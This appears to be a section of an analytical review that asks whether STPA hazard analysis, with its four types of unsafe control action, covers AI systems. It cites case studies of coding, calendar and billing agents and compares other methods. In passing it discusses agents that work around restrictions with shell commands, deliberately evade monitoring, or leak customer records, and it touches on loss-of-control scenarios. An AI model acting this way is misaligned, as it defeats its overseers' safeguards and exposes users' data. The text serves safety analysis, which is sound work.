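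*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* classifies some commands that had no effect and some incorrect feedback under the four types, but the handbook assigns both to loss scenarios.

Some hazards could be classified either as unsafe control actions (UCAs) or as step-four scenarios, in which the controller issues the right command and the result is unsafe anyway. One loss scenario in the coding-agent study concerns output that is safe in isolation but creates a vulnerability in combination with what is already in the system. The researchers put it in step four, but an analyst could include the existing code in the context and write a UCA: "The agent adds code that is unsafe together with the code already there." The researchers also put an agent that works around a restriction in step four, as a controlled process responding badly to a command. But the workaround may itself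 consist of shell commands that the agent issued, which could also be analyzed as UCAs.

| What went wrong | Where the researchers put it | Where the handbook's rules put it |
|---|---|---|
| The drone turns away from a tree too weakly | Wrong duration | Provided, with a wrong amount |
| A command to restrict an AI system has no effect | A new label, "not effective" | Step four |
| Developers of an image generator receive incomplete safety requirements | A UCA caused by poor coordination | Step four |
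| New code is unsafe only in combination with old code | Step four | Step four or "provided", depending on the context |

None of these cases needs a fifth type. They show that when a hazard fits awkwardly, analysts tend to put it in the nearest column, invent a label for it, or move it to step four. A count of only the openly reported misfits would be zero.

### An analysis without the four types

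Doshi and colleagues provide a small but more independent check, because their version of STPA doesn't use the four types. For their calendar agent, they asked who has a stake in the system and what each person values. They then turned each value into a loss and looked for behavior that could cause it. For example, a user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information.

Doshi and colleagues arrived at two requirements. Emails about a changed event must contain only essential details, and the agent must promptly notify every attendee of a change. An email that reveals a medical appointment breaks the first requirement and is an unsafe control action of the "provided" type. A missing notification breaks the second and is "not provided", while a slow one is "too late". These violations fit the four types even though the analysis did not require sorting them that way. However, two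 requirements for one simple agent are a very small sample, and Doshi and colleagues deliberately left out general-purpose agents.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* also does not fully address the cases most likely to cause trouble: systems with several AI agents, AI that improves itself or changes its own training, systems with no single controller, and controllers that combine people and AI. These gaps overlap with the weak points of the reconstructed proof, which assumes one controller with a fixed set of actions. An AI system that modifies itself, for example, might gain actions that nobody has listed.

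In the same study, the researchers call it an open question whether their framework applies to AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in all areas, and note that there can be no evidence on this yet. If nobody could control such a system, no effective control structure would exist for it. The researchers suggest that trying to draw one could still be useful, because it might convince designers not to build the system.

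### Other methods

Another hazard analysis method might find hazards that STPA's types can't describe. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* applies two other methods to the same coding agent. The first, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), looks for gaps in a description of how an organization intends to control something. The researchers wrote such a description from legislation and AI companies' published safety rules, and found about 50 points where it was incomplete or inconsistent. For example, it names someone who can approve temporary use of a model before a full audit, but nobody who can pause or restrict a model's use.

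The second, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), examines how ordinary variation in people's work can combine to cause harm. The researchers described four patterns. In one, staff gradually add exceptions to the agent's permissions and remove monitoring rules that never catch anything, while reviewers have more and more code to check. Each change is reasonable, but all the safeguards weaken at the same time. In another, the agent's code and tests become part of the codebase, so staff increasingly judge its new work against its old work.

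The researchers say such outcomes can emerge "without any discrete control failure", but their own list of hazards includes safeguards that don't match the agent's abilities, and a UCA can create that hazard. Staff might remove one monitoring rule too many, which is a UCA of the "provided" type, or fail to strengthen the safeguards after a model upgrade, which is "not provided". The study's table includes neither UCA because none of its seven control actions was about setting monitoring rules or updating safeguards. FRAM helped to expose missing control actions, which the existing types could then have covered.

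FRAM also has a weakness when applied to goal-directed controllers. It assumes that variation comes from people and systems doing their best under imperfect conditions, and an agent that deliberately evaded monitoring would violate that assumption. The researchers also had to adapt FRAM because it normally treats technology as varying little, which isn't true of AI agents.

The study doesn't report how many hazards each method found or missed, which would have been hard to do without a list of known hazards for comparison. The chat-monitoring study did not compare STPA with alternatives. The published work on AI systems therefore gives some idea of what each method is good at, but doesn't measure how much STPA overlooks.

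### How much do analysts differ?

The coding-agent researchers expect that other analysts with the same documents would draw different control structures and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which still depend on an analyst's judgment but let others inspect it. Rismani and colleagues warn that an analyst's values affect the result, and suggest that several analysts with different backgrounds compare their lists. In their own study, the lead author carried out the analyses and the other two authors reviewed them. Neither team measured how much results differ between analysts.

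Tetteh and colleagues measured agreement between language models' analyses and found that the result depends heavily on how a program compares two lists. Their first version matched items by identifier, so it reported total disagreement when models gave the same controllers different names. A later version counted shared words. Comparing items by meaning then showed 43 to 61 percentage points more agreement than the word count did on losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints. Two analysts can therefore seem to disagree about hazards when they have only worded them differently.

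Tetteh and colleagues also had their tool analyze its own design, with controllers that included the language model, the program that checks the model's output and the engineer on call. They had already used an analysis like this to derive eight principles for governing these tools, including logging every call to the model. The tool's analysis covered all eight principles when it ran on a pair of strong models and three when it ran on a weaker pair. Both pairs used the same tool and the same four types, so the types alone did not determine what the analysis found.

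### A method that expects surprises

Harel (2026), in *STPD*, argues that nobody can map all unsafe control actions of a complex system in advance, because the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of variables. If so, engineers could build systems that cope with unlisted actions. Harel proposes an extension called system-theoretic process design, which treats surprises during operation as normal.

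One of Harel's examples is a friendly-fire accident near Kandahar in 2001. A GPS device reset when its battery was replaced, and the coordinates it supplied changed from those of a Taliban target to its own. The device had returned to navigation mode while its users were still directing an attack, though its hardware had not malfunctioned.

Harel proposes that engineers define a limited number of scenarios, such as "navigation" and "attack", and specify which modes and commands each scenario permits. All parts of the system share a record of the active scenario, and the system checks each part's behavior against that record while running. If the GPS device is in navigation mode during an attack, normal operation stops until the device's mode matches the scenario again. If the system can't determine which scenario applies, it switches to a safe mode that allows only conservative actions.

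This is an objection to relying on a complete list of UCAs, but it doesn't show that the four types are incomplete. The UCA "The user transmits the device's coordinates as the target when they are the user's own position" is of the "provided" type. Harel's design process still uses STPA to work out the control actions.

For the billing agent, the proposal would catch some unexpected actions and miss others. If the active scenario is "run the approved tests", a script that contacts an outside address doesn't fit, so the system could stop it even if nobody had listed that UCA. But if the scenario is "answer a supplier", sending a screenshot fits, even one that shows customer records. And if the safe mode blocks all messages, it also blocks the warning that customers are about to be charged twice.

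Harel acknowledges that the method depends on well-chosen scenarios and doesn't solve software bugs, faulty sensors or cyberattacks. It still needs a formal definition and empirical tests.

### Why a lack of misfits is weak evidence

A standard STPA table has a column for each of the four types of unsafe control action but none for "unsafe in some other way", so analysts record only those four types. The tool by Tetteh and colleagues is especially strict, because a language model that identified a fifth type would have nowhere to record it.

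Six studies without a misfit are only weak evidence that the four types are exhaustive, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a fifth type exists, and each study has a 10 percent chance of noticing and reporting it. If the studies are independent, the chance that none of them reports it is 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. If no fifth type exists, the chance is 100 percent. Somebody who began with even odds should then be about 65 percent confident that the four types are exhaustive. That confidence should be lower still because the studies aren't fully independent, since their researchers all learned the types from the same body of work.

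The broad meaning of "provided" makes misfits even rarer. An analyst who is unsure where to put a harmful action can nearly always write that the agent provided it in the wrong context. The drone's weak maneuvers could have gone in that category, as could the coding agent's unsafe combinations of code. An exhaustive classification should allow this, but it also means that readers can't tell from a completed table whether the analyst found the category helpful or used it as a last resort.

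A better study would separate finding hazards from sorting them. One group could read accounts of real incidents, such as the 44 in METR's catalogue, and describe in their own words what the agent did or failed to do. A second group, working separately, could sort the descriptions into the four types or mark them "none of these" or "can't tell". The researchers would then count how often the sorters chose each option and how often they disagreed. The sample should include incidents with several agents, unlisted actions and physical side effects, since hazards from ordinary commands would probably all fit the four types again.
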